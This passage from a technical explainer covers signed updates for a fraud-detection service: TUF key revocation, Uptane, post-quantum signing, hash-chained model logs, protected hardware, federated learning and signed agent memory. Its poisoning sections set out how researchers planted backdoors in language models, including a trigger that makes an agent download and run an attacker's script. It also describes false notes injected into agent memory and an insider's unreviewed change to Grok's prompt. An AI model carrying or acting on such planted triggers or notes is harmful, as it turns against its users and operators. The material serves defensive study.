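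### Replacing a stolen key

Samuel and colleagues recount two break-ins in August 2008 that show why an operator needs to have a way to withdraw keys in place before anything goes wrong. In one, an intruder got into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. Staff typed the signing key's passphrase on that machine, so the intruder might have captured it. Fedora sent its users a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, but a thief with the old key could have signed such a package too.

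At about the same time, an intruder at Red Hat, which also publishes a version of Linux, signed several malicious copies of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login. Red Hat believed that special hardware had kept the intruder from copying the signing key, but it had no secure way to tell computers to stop trusting the malicious packages.

Under The Update Framework, the root role revokes a key by signing a new root file that no longer lists it. If version 1 of the root file requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, version 2 needs at least two signatures from keys listed in version 1 and three from keys listed in version 2. The operator has to keep every past root file available so that a server that has been off for years can go from version 1 to the newest, checking each step.

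If the operator has replaced the timestamp or snapshot keys, the client also deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files. This undoes a fast-forward attack, because the deletion removes the stored version number of two billion and the client accepts normal numbers again.

An attacker can try to withhold the new root file so that clients keep trusting a stolen key. This requires no root keys, but it stops working when the client's current root file expires. If that file is valid for three years, the attack could last that long, which is a good reason not to choose the longest convenient validity period.

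If a thief obtains enough root keys to meet the threshold, operators have no reliable remote remedy. The specification advises them to assume that the thief has already taken over the machines, and they have to deliver new root keys by another trusted route. Replacing a lesser key stops further misuse but doesn't remove a malicious rule file that a server has already loaded, so the service still needs a kill switch.

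### Uptane's two repositories

The fraud service's servers can all run the same model, but a car contains many small computers from different suppliers, and the right combination of updates varies from car to car. Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, uses the same four roles but divides the work between two repositories, each with its own keys.

The Image repository holds all the approved updates. It is mostly controlled by people and changes fairly rarely. The Director repository is mostly automatic and selects the updates a particular car should install. Suppose a supplier finishes new software for the brake controller in a range of SUVs. The supplier signs it, and the manufacturer adds it to the Image repository. When one of these cars next connects, it sends the Director a signed report of what it has installed. The Director compares the report with its records, identifies compatible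 updates, and signs a list of updates for that car.

The car's main update computer, called the Primary, accepts an update only if the Director and Image repositories both list it with the same file name, length and digests. The Director must be able to sign updates at any time, so its keys are kept online, where they are easier to steal. A thief with these keys still can't make the Primary accept his own file, because the Image repository doesn't list it. He could try to send a genuine update that is too old or meant for other hardware, so Uptane recommends, but doesn't require, that both repositories also list a release counter and the compatible hardware. The thief could still withhold updates or choose genuine ones that don't work together.

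Some of a car's computers are too weak to check both repositories. Uptane lets them check only the Director's list and rely on the Primary for the rest, so a thief with the Director's keys would also have to take over the Primary or the car's internal network to attack them. The simplest form of this check leaves out the root file, so these computers have no secure way to learn that the Director's key has changed.

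Cars also spend long periods offline and can miss a change of keys. Uptane requires every computer that receives updates to have a secure source of time, and to leave the factory with the current time or a recent one. It also requires a message that lists no updates to name the vehicle. Otherwise an attacker could record the message from one car and replay it to another that needs a repair.

### Signatures that withstand quantum computers

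A large quantum computer could break all three signature schemes in The Update Framework's reference software. Nobody is known to have built one, but anyone who did could work out private keys from public ones, so storing the private keys in separate safes would no longer protect them.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) treats firmware, the basic software built into a device, as the urgent case. According to NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), once a device is in use, manufacturers often can't change the program that checks its firmware signatures, so the device keeps its original signature scheme for as long as it is used. NSA's rules apply only to US national security systems. New purchases for them must comply by 1 January 2027, and the new algorithms become mandatory by the end of 2031, with some exceptions.

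NSA approves three schemes for signing software and firmware. Two, LMS and XMSS, rest on well-studied hash functions, and NSA wants manufacturers to start using them now. But each LMS or XMSS key can make only a limited number of signatures and must never use the same internal secret twice. The signer therefore needs hardware that keeps count, and restoring an old backup can be dangerous because it can reset the count. The third scheme, ML-DSA, doesn't need a counter. For the fraud service, LMS would suit the root keys and the quarterly models, and ML-DSA would be easier for timestamps.

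Other US federal systems have more time. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, tells agencies to change the digital signatures of their most important systems in 2031 and to finish the rest by 2035. The memorandum covers signatures in general and sets no separate date for updates. It puts encryption keys first, by the end of 2030. That order makes sense because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, but he can't forge an update until he has a quantum computer. This reasoning is weaker for a device that will still trust today's key in 2040. The Czech Republic reverses the order, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*. Firmware and software signing is due "as soon as possible", and encryption is due by 2030 or the early 2030s.

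An operator can also require signatures from both an old and a new scheme on the same file, so that a forger has to break both. Vought permits this but calls it a resource-intensive stopgap. NSA doesn't require it and points out that the added complexity can make a system less secure, because products fail more often through programming and configuration errors than through broken algorithms.

Operators who use The Update Framework can change signature schemes the same way they replace a stolen key, by signing a new root file that lists the new keys. Before the change, clients need software that can check the new signatures. The operator also has to sign the new root file with the old keys, so the change must be finished while those keys are still secure.

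## Updates that a system learns for itself

The fraud service can sign its models and rule files, but it changes merchants' thresholds without issuing a release that it could sign. If the service has 5,000 merchants and adjusts each merchant's threshold once a minute, it makes 7.2 million changes a day, and nobody reviews them.

The server could sign each new threshold automatically, but it would need a signing key on the machine that does the learning. An intruder on that machine could change a threshold and sign the result. Even without an intruder, the signature would show only that the learning program produced the threshold. Designers therefore protect other parts of the process.

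| Approach | What an outsider can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the inputs | Who supplied the training data | Whether the data are true, and what the program did with them |
| Sign the training program and run it on protected hardware | Which program produced the new state | Whether the program and its data were sound |
| Record every state in a chain | Whether anyone has rewritten the history | Whether the records were true when the system wrote them |

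An operator can combine protected hardware with public logs. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on keeping evidence of what agents do, mentions a system called Atlas that uses both to trace how a model was made.

### Signed inputs

In the fraud service, each merchant would sign the fraud reports and complaints it sends. The learning program would check every signature against a list of accepted sources and ignore anything that didn't match. Each report would also need a serial number inside the signed part. Otherwise somebody could resend one genuine report a hundred times, and the threshold would move as if there had been a hundred frauds.

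For agents that learn from outcomes, FINOS recommends filtering outside data, grading its quality and restricting who may write to the data stores. Signatures make the write restrictions easier to enforce. A merchant who wants fewer declined payments could still sign invented complaints, but the operator can later find and remove everything that merchant sent.

### Training inside protected hardware

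A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the machine's administrator. It can also produce an attestation, evidence that a particular program, identified by its digest, is running inside genuine protected hardware. The fraud service could use one as follows.

1. Engineers review the training program and publish its signed digest.
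2. The processor loads the program into the protected area and computes the digest itself.
3. It signs a report containing that digest, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The program adjusts the thresholds. It signs the new ones, along with digests of the old thresholds and the data, using a key named in the report.
5. Each payment server checks the report, the program's digest and the signature before it uses the thresholds.

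A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how, by whom and from what inputs an update was made. With it, people can review the one program that produces the updates instead of millions of thresholds. Like a signature, the attestation does not protect against poisoned data, because the program will learn from that data as designed.

Adjusting a few thousand thresholds takes little computing power. Training a large model is harder because it needs graphics processors (GPUs), and most of the protected hardware in use today covers only the main processor. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes that the protected processor keep the model, send the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU, and repeat a random sample of them to check the answers.

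Sampling is much more likely to detect widespread tampering than a single altered batch. Suppose the processor rechecks 5% of the batches. It has a 95% chance of missing a single altered batch, but if someone has altered 50 batches, the chance of missing all of them is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

The protected area can include newer GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the main processor and the GPU each provide a report, and the hardware encrypts the link between them. The GPU releases its session keys only after both reports pass. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that encrypting data on its way in and out can still slow training substantially.

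### A chain of model states

The third approach leaves the learning alone and makes its history hard to rewrite. After each update, the system computes

h(t) = H(h(t−1), digest of weights, digest of data batch, metadata)

Here H is a hash function, h(t−1) is the chain value from the previous update, and the metadata might include the time and the version of the training program. Each value depends on the one before, so changing an old record changes every value after it.

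A toy hash function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous chain value by 37, adds the digest of the weights, the digest of the data batch and the hour, and keeps the last three digits. One merchant's threshold, in hundredths, stands in for the digest of the weights. The chain starts at 412. In the first update the threshold rises to 0.81, the data batch has the digest 215 and the hour is 14. The calculation is 37 × 412 + 81 + 215 + 14 = 15,554, so the new chain value is 554.

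| Record | Threshold | Data digest | Hour | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 215 | 14 | 554 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 630 | 15 | 233 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 548 | 16 | 276 |

The jump to 0.90 let a lot of fraud through, and an employee who wants to hide the jump changes the value in record 2 to 0.82. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets one of three results, depending on how thorough the employee was.

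| What the employee changed | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|
| The threshold in record 2 | Record 2 should have the chain value 225 but has 233 |
| Also the chain value in record 2 | Record 2 passes, but record 3 should have 980 and has 276 |
| Also the chain value in record 3 | Every record passes, and the chain ends in 980 |

With the toy function, the employee could have raised the data digest by eight to keep the old chain value. A real hash function such as SHA-256 rules this out. The checking tools in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) and *AuditWeave* (2026) recompute the chain this way and report where it breaks.

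Recomputing a long chain takes time. According to *NovaFabric*, researchers have since arranged records in a tree, so the number of digests needed to check one record grows only with the logarithm of the total. Checking one record among a million takes about 20 digests.

A chain would also help with phones that retrain their own models. Checking such a model against one fixed digest rejects legitimate changes, but the phone could instead check it against the digest of the latest recorded state. Because the records hold only digests, an auditor who wants to test an old state also needs a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a learner's state at one moment. The auditor can then use the recorded digest to confirm that the copy is the right one.

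### Keeping the latest value somewhere else

The most thorough employee leaves a chain with no errors in it. The auditor can detect the change only if they had already saved the chain's original final value, 276, somewhere the employee couldn't reach. Even then, the auditor can't tell from the mismatch which record changed. If they had also saved 554 after the first update, they would know that the change came later.

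Deleting records is even easier. If record 3 is removed, the chain ends in 233 and still passes every check. To catch such deletions, *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening agents that work on genetic sequences, lets the checker supply the latest value and the number of records from an independent source. In its current version, one administrator controls both the log and the checker, and the paper acknowledges that the chain does not detect a rewrite by that administrator.

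Someone with no interest in changing the history should hold the outside copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's cloud log, whose integrity check assumes that Amazon is trustworthy and so fails in a dispute with Amazon. If a merchant claims that the fraud service loosened its threshold without cause, the service is a party to the dispute, so the merchant or an outside auditor should hold the latest value.

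How often the system should send a value to someone outside depends on how much history the operator is willing to lose. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, suggests sending one after every privileged action in high-risk settings and once per mission in a low-risk simulator. If the fraud service sends a value every hour, an intruder can rewrite up to an hour of records before anyone outside has a value to check them against.

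None of this makes the original records true. A learning program that writes 0.82 while using 0.90 produces a perfectly consistent chain.

### Nagaraj's log for self-updating models

Bank supervisors' guidance on model risk assumes that the model in use is the one an independent validator approved. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a log for models that break this assumption by updating their own weights. The log combines a chain of states with measurements of how much the model's behaviour has changed.

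The validator and the firm first agree on a fixed set of test inputs. After each update, the system compares the model's answers on these inputs with its answers before the update. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. For one input it is

δ = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the old probability of each answer, q is the new one, and the sum covers all possible answers. If a payment's probability of fraud falls from 0.90 to 0.80, δ is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.037.

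Measuring the change in the weights would be simpler but less informative. In one of Nagaraj's simulations, two weight changes of the same size but in different directions had different effects, with one altering the model's answers about 2.3 times as much as the other.

The system writes a log entry only when the accumulated divergence since the last entry exceeds a set amount. Over 500 simulated updates, a frozen model produced no entries, a slowly changing one produced 29 and a quickly changing one produced 128. Each entry contains a chain value, a timestamp and four measurements, so it is much smaller than the model. States between entries have no digest of their own, because the system computes a chain value only when it writes an entry.

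A running total catches slow drift. After each update, the system adds δ to the total, subtracts a set amount for normal change, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. Suppose the normal amount is 0.002 and the alarm is at 0.010. An update with a δ of 0.004 adds only 0.002 to the total, but five in a row raise it from zero to 0.010. In Nagaraj's scheme, the lower of two alarms triggers 24 hours of testing alongside the live system, and the higher one requires a person's approval.

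Nagaraj concludes that such logs narrow periodic audits but cannot replace them. Any test on a model's answers has limited precision, so changes too small to register can add up between audits. The test inputs may also miss the kind of payment on which the model has changed. An auditor therefore still has to inspect the weights directly from time to time, and the log indicates when the model changed and by how much. Nagaraj suggests a simple rule for the interval:

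longest time between audits = tolerable hidden change ÷ fastest plausible hidden change per week

If the operator can tolerate a change of 0.10 and expects at most 0.01 a week to go unnoticed, audits should be no more than ten weeks apart. The operator has to assume the weekly figure because it can't be read from the log.

The simulations use a model with 24 parameters and 80 test inputs. They confirm that the mathematics works as stated, but Nagaraj doesn't present them as evidence about large models. In the test of the chain, altering the third of ten states by 0.01 changed all eight chain values from that point on, which any sound hash function would guarantee. The argument for keeping audits is stronger because it depends on the limits of testing, which apply to models of any size.

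### Preventing a reset of the learner

Protected hardware has to save the learner's state between training runs, usually on an ordinary disk. It encrypts the state and adds a check against alteration, so the server's administrator can't read or edit it. But the administrator can replace the file with last week's copy, which passes the same check. This rollback attack would undo a week of adjustments to the fraud service's thresholds.

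*MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for models that hospitals or other data owners train repeatedly on sensitive records. The system adds random noise during training so the finished model reveals little about any one person. Each run uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. A reset would restore the used part of the budget, and someone who could repeat a run often enough with fresh noise could average the noise away.

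The defence adapts an earlier system called Memoir. It needs a small, separate store that the administrator can't rewrite at will, such as the security chip found in many computers. The store holds a single chain value, computed from all the training data so far:

history(n) = H(history(n−1), data(n))

A training run then has these steps.

1. The protected program receives new data and loads its saved state from the disk.
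2. It compares the chain value in the saved state with the one in the separate store and stops if they differ.
3. It saves the new data, adds them to the chain and writes the new chain value to the store.
4. It trains the model and deducts the run from the privacy budget.
5. It saves the new model, budget and chain value to the disk.

If the administrator supplies an old state, its chain value doesn't match and the program stops at step 2. This chain can leave out a digest of the weights because the program fixes its source of random numbers at the start, so the same data in the same order always give the same model.

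Step 3 has to come before training. An earlier system, ElephantDP, updated its store after training. Kirschte and colleagues point out that an administrator could then start a run, time its operations, stop it before it saved anything, and repeat this without limit. These timings can reveal information about the data. Writing the chain value first commits the program to the run before training starts.

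A crash during training leaves the store one step ahead of the disk. The program then loads the old state, adds the saved data to its chain and continues only if the result matches the store, so it can repeat the interrupted run but not start a different one.

In Kirschte and colleagues' tests, this protection added 5.0 seconds to each training run and 0.5 seconds to the initial set-up. Recovery after a crash took another 5.0 seconds. Authentication took most of that time, while saving or loading the state took about a thousandth of a second. The delay would hardly matter if the fraud service retrained its thresholds once an hour, but if it retrained them once a minute, the delay would take up a twelfth of the time.

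The administrator can still switch the server off, and the privacy guarantee holds only if at least one data owner is honest. Like other defences against rollback, this one also stops the operator from restoring an earlier state unless they provide for it separately.

### Pooled updates from many merchants

Some merchants may refuse to send their customers' records to the fraud service. With federated learning, 1,000 of them could each train the fraud model on their own payments and send only the resulting changes. If every merchant signs its update, the service can reject updates from outsiders and count each merchant once. The signature doesn't show that the merchant trained on real payments, or that it trained the model at all.

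The service could look for suspicious updates, but an update can reveal something about the data behind it. Secure aggregation hides individual updates by letting the server learn only their sum. In a common form, each pair of merchants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose merchants A, B and C have updates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. A and B share the number 7, A and C share 4, and B and C share 9.

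- A sends 0.2 + 7 + 4 = 11.2
- B sends 0.1 − 7 + 9 = 2.1
- C sends 0.3 − 4 − 9 = −12.7

The three messages add up to 0.6, the same as the real updates. In practice, systems draw the random numbers from such a large range that a single message reveals nothing.

This also hides dishonest updates. If C's real update were 50, it would send 37, which looks no stranger than −12.7. The sum would be 50.3, and the server couldn't tell who was responsible.

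### Proving that an update is small

A merchant can use a zero-knowledge proof to show the receiver that its hidden update stays within a size limit without revealing anything else about the update. The proof has to apply to the same update that the merchant masked or encrypted. Otherwise, the merchant could prove that one update is within the limit and send a different one.

Two common measures of an update's size are its largest number, ignoring signs, and the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the update (0.3, −0.4), these are 0.4 and 0.5.

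Earlier protocols made such proofs possible but slow. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) needs three rounds of messages between the server and its clients, the devices or organisations taking part, regardless of how many clients there are. The best earlier protocol needed 9 to 13 rounds with 1,000 clients. Fewer rounds help because the server has to wait for messages in each one, and phones respond slowly and some drop out. Each client does about 1.6 times as much computing as before, but the whole calculation ran up to 8.9 times faster. Each additional client adds a few milliseconds to the server's computing time.

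These results assume that at most 5% of clients are dishonest, that at most 5% drop out, and that the server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn what it can. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) bases similar proofs on lattice mathematics, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. Its proofs can also identify a client whose random numbers don't match those of its partners.

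Limiting the size of each update slows dishonest merchants but doesn't stop them from sending false updates. Without a limit, one merchant among 1,000 can send an update of 1,000 and shift the average by 1 in a single round. With a limit of 1, even 50 dishonest merchants acting together can shift it by only 0.05 per round. But if they push in the same direction for 20 rounds and nothing pushes back, they also shift it by 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that malicious clients can still misreport their data within the permitted range.

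A server that can see the individual updates can filter them. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), the server compares the direction of each update with that of all the updates combined and leaves out any that differ too much. The clients publish commitments, which fix their updates without revealing them. The server then proves to everyone that it applied the filter correctly and added up the remaining updates. Under several simulated attacks, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average, and the proofs took minutes to produce and check.

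With this filter, the server sees every update. Lesaignoux and colleagues left out secure aggregation because they considered solving every problem at once too much for a single article. They list other systems that filter updates while keeping them private, such as ShieldFL, which compares the directions of encrypted updates. Such comparisons take a lot of computation, and these systems rarely deal with a server that manipulates the result. If the merchants are banks with strict duties of confidentiality, the fraud service could accept the extra computation or settle for a limit on the size of updates. The filter also lets through harmful updates that point in roughly the same direction as the others.

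### Agent memories and skills

Suppose the fraud service adds an agent that reads merchants' e-mails, investigates disputes and saves notes for later cases. Each note is a small learned update, and the service that stores it can attach a cryptographic check. *SMSR* (2026) computes the following tag for every entry:

tag = HMAC(secret key, content, session, time)

HMAC works like a signature, except that the same secret key both makes and checks the tag. That is enough if one server does both, but an outside auditor would need an ordinary signature, because anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one. When the agent searches its memory, the server returns only entries with valid tags. An intruder who writes directly to the database can't produce a valid tag without the key.

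The tag doesn't help if a false note arrives through the normal route. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested one defence that signs entries and another that looks for unusual ones. Both failed once an attacker controlled a component with permission to write, because the forged entries had valid signatures and looked ordinary. The paper proposes checking entries against what the agent actually did. For instance, a note that a bank confirmed a merchant's identity should match a record of the agent contacting the bank.

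Summaries cause a related problem even when no component is compromised. For example, a merchant sends an e-mail claiming that refunds from its store never need review. The agent summarises the e-mail and saves the claim as a note, which the memory service signs. The signature correctly names the memory service, but the claim came from the merchant. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a signature shows who signed an entry, not what the entry came from.

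The remedy is to keep a record of each entry's origin and attach it to everything the agent derives from that entry. According to *MutMem* (2026), which compares recent designs, MemLineage signs each entry and records which earlier entries it came from. The system then doesn't let outside material justify a sensitive action. In the fraud service, the agent could still read the note about refunds but couldn't use it to approve a refund.

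*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches what a signed entry might contain. The entry would link the note to the user's request, the step in the agent's plan, the tool that supplied the content and the permission for saving it. It would also name the signer and give an expiry date. The signature has to cover all these fields, or an intruder could change the note's recorded origin from "merchant's e-mail" to "bank" without altering the text.

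Some systems add a trust score. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores, with each entry, the writing agent's identity and its score at the time, how the entry arrived, and a list of later changes. In one simulated test, an agent behaved well and then began to write contradictory entries, and its score fell by 72%. The entries it wrote before the fall still show the higher score, so an operator would have to look them up by author and review them again.

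A skill from an outside publisher can have a signed manifest like any other folder of files. Once the agent rewrites the skill from experience, the publisher's signature no longer matches, and the publisher cannot judge the new version. The agent's platform can sign the new version instead and list the original skill and the tasks that led to the change. For skills that can move money, the operator could also require a reviewer's signature before the agent uses them. This is practical because an agent rewrites a skill far less often than the fraud service adjusts a threshold.

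Recording the origin of each entry also helps when an operator removes a skill, because the entries it wrote usually remain. If each entry is labeled with the skill that wrote it, the operator can find those entries and everything the agent derived from them, and withdraw them together.

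## Harmful updates that carry a valid signature

Before the release system signs the April fraud model, someone may have slipped false examples into the training data or tampered with the computers that trained it. An employee may also have used legitimate access to skip the review.

Poisoned data is the hardest of these to notice because the attacker never has to enter the company's systems. For example, the fraud service's dispute agent runs on a language model from an outside developer. Such models learn from public web text, which anyone can publish.

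### 250 poisoned documents

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as an unusual word, appears in the input. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model could mean millions of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

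They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard amount of data was about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per weight, so larger models were trained on more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models in total, including variations in the amount of data and three repeats of each set-up.

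A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is low for fluent text and high for random text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The researchers counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but 100 documents weren't enough.

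The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but the extra clean text in the larger training sets did not weaken the attack. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-weight model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result.

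The study is strong evidence about how many documents an attacker needs, but it is weak evidence about serious harm, and gibberish is one of the easiest behaviours to plant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. When they continued training on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened. Anthropic's own account notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into a training set, because someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

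### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without altering the model again.

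Some of the poison consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. The rest stated the link between trigger and command as fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine repair. The prose worked far better. With one kind of trigger, it succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that a habit of responding is easier for later training to overwrite than a belief about the world.

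The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". A user at the targeted company would type such a path during normal work, so the attacker wouldn't have to send the agent anything. When the trigger was instead a rare string of characters planted in text the agent read, the success rate fell to 10.5%.

These percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. An agent that issued it once in every 200 attempts would score about 15% (1 − 0.995^32). Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

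Ordinary tests would have given a developer no reason to withhold a signature. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the malicious command.

The attack needed many more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor. Poisoning 0.1% of the data meant about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages are enough to take over an agent.

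The number of poisoned examples required varies with the behaviour and the stage of training. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant hidden tool calls by fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The backdoor no longer stayed hidden once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, which limited how many an attacker could add.

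Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests was enough to plant one. A round of clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated it. The same method left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost unchanged. The two experiments planted different behaviours at different stages, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer can't assume that later clean training will undo the effects of poisoned data.

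### A compromised build process

An intruder who controls the machine that builds the finished product can corrupt it even if the data is good and the staff are honest. In the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, intruders installed a program that waited for the company to build its Orion product. During each build, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates and distributed them to as many as 18,000 customers. The attack was discovered only in December of that year.

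Engineers who reviewed the stored source code would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious file existed only while the build was running. An intruder on the fraud service's training platform could similarly add a few thousand false transactions after the reviewers had approved the data. As with converted models, a second team could detect this by repeating the training exactly on separate machines and comparing digests.

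### The change to Grok's instructions

An insider can make a harmful update without poisoning data or breaking in. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator adds to every conversation. Editing this prompt changes the chatbot's behaviour immediately, without new training.

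In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI acknowledged that the person had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

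According to Newsday (2025), xAI had blamed an employee for a similar incident in February, when Grok received instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. A co-founder said the employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. So xAI had three months' notice that one person acting alone could change the prompt.

xAI did not say whether it signed prompts at the time. A signing program that accepted any prompt from an authorised employee would have signed this one too.

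### Separating the author from the approver

The obvious remedy is to require a second person to review each change. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework of increasingly strict requirements for producing software. At the highest level of *Source*, one part of the framework, two trusted people must review every change to the protected version of the source. SLSA (2025) describes this as the strongest available control against many attempts to tamper with source code, but puts it at the top level because small projects find it hard to adopt; a project with one maintainer, for example, has no second reviewer.

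Whether this rule would have stopped the change to Grok depends on how the employee got round the review, which xAI hasn't explained. It also depends on where the company enforces the rule.

| How the change could have happened | Review required in the source repository | Server requires signatures from author and approver |
|---|---|---|
| The employee merged the change without a reviewer | Stops it | Stops it |
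| The employee edited the live prompt directly | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| A colleague approved it without reading it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

A check on the server covers more cases because every prompt has to pass it, whatever its route. The approver's signature must cover the digest of the exact text, or the author could alter the prompt after approval. The server must also confirm that the two signatures belong to different people, because one employee with two keys could meet a simple threshold on the number of keys. Changes to the list of approvers need the same protection, or an administrator could add a second account of his own.

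Publishing updates helps people discover a bad change only if the published record is tied to what the servers run. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI said the posts followed an update to "an upstream code path". xAI's explanation quoted a line from the system prompt. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history, which the company still updated by hand. He recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. Under a stricter design, the servers would reject any prompt whose digest is missing from the public record.

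For the fraud service, requiring a second signature on each quarterly model adds little work. Requiring one on the hourly rule files is harder, because waiting for an approver at 3 a.m. could leave a batch of stolen cards usable for hours. The service could let an analyst publish a narrow emergency rule alone if the rule expires after an hour unless a colleague signs it.

### What a provenance attestation records

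The approver of a model can't interpret its weights, so the review has to rely on information about how the model was made. A provenance attestation supplies that information in a signed form that a program can check.

SLSA attestations, like the OpenSSF signing format, use in-toto statements. In SLSA's build format, the statement describes the inputs and the process. For the April fraud model, it might contain the following.

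| Part of the attestation | Content for the April model |
|---|---|
| Subject | The name and digest of each model file |
| Build definition | The type of job, the settings the data scientist chose, and the digests of the training program and the transactions |
| Run details | The platform that ran the training, and when |

The training platform should sign this attestation with a key that the data scientists can't use. If they wrote and signed it themselves, it would be no more reliable than their word.

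Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of attestations that starts with the training data. The developer computes a digest of every document and combines them in a tree to produce one digest for the whole collection. A signed statement about the data contains that digest. The statement about the weights contains a digest of the data statement, and the statement about the deployed model contains a digest of the weights statement. An auditor can work backwards from a running model and check each link. The developer can also prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the rest.

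Sharif's proposal is one person's draft, not a standard, and this version expired on 2 October 2026. Sharif also states that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise models of any size, which goes well beyond what Souly and colleagues tested.

### Checking the chain against a policy

An attestation can stop an update only after a verifier compares it with rules set in advance, which SLSA's *Build Track* calls expectations. The fraud service's verifier could make these checks before the service releases the April model.

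1. Each statement has a valid signature from a party trusted to make that kind of claim. The data team can vouch for transactions but not for a training run.
2. The digests in the training statement match the model files.
3. The training took place on the service's own platform, with the reviewed program and permitted settings.
4. Every input has an acceptable statement of its own, and every data source is on the approved list.
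5. Somebody other than the model's author has signed an approval for these exact files.

Suppose a data scientist trains a model on a laptop and adds a file of transactions from an unknown website to the training data. The model performs well, and the data scientist has permission to submit models for signing. Without the policy, the release system would sign the model, but under the policy it fails at step 3 because the training platform never issued a statement about it.

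A verifier can run these checks and issue a signed summary recording that a model with a given digest met a given policy. Each payment server can then check the summary instead of repeating the checks. SLSA recommends formats for both provenance and verification summaries but doesn't require those formats.

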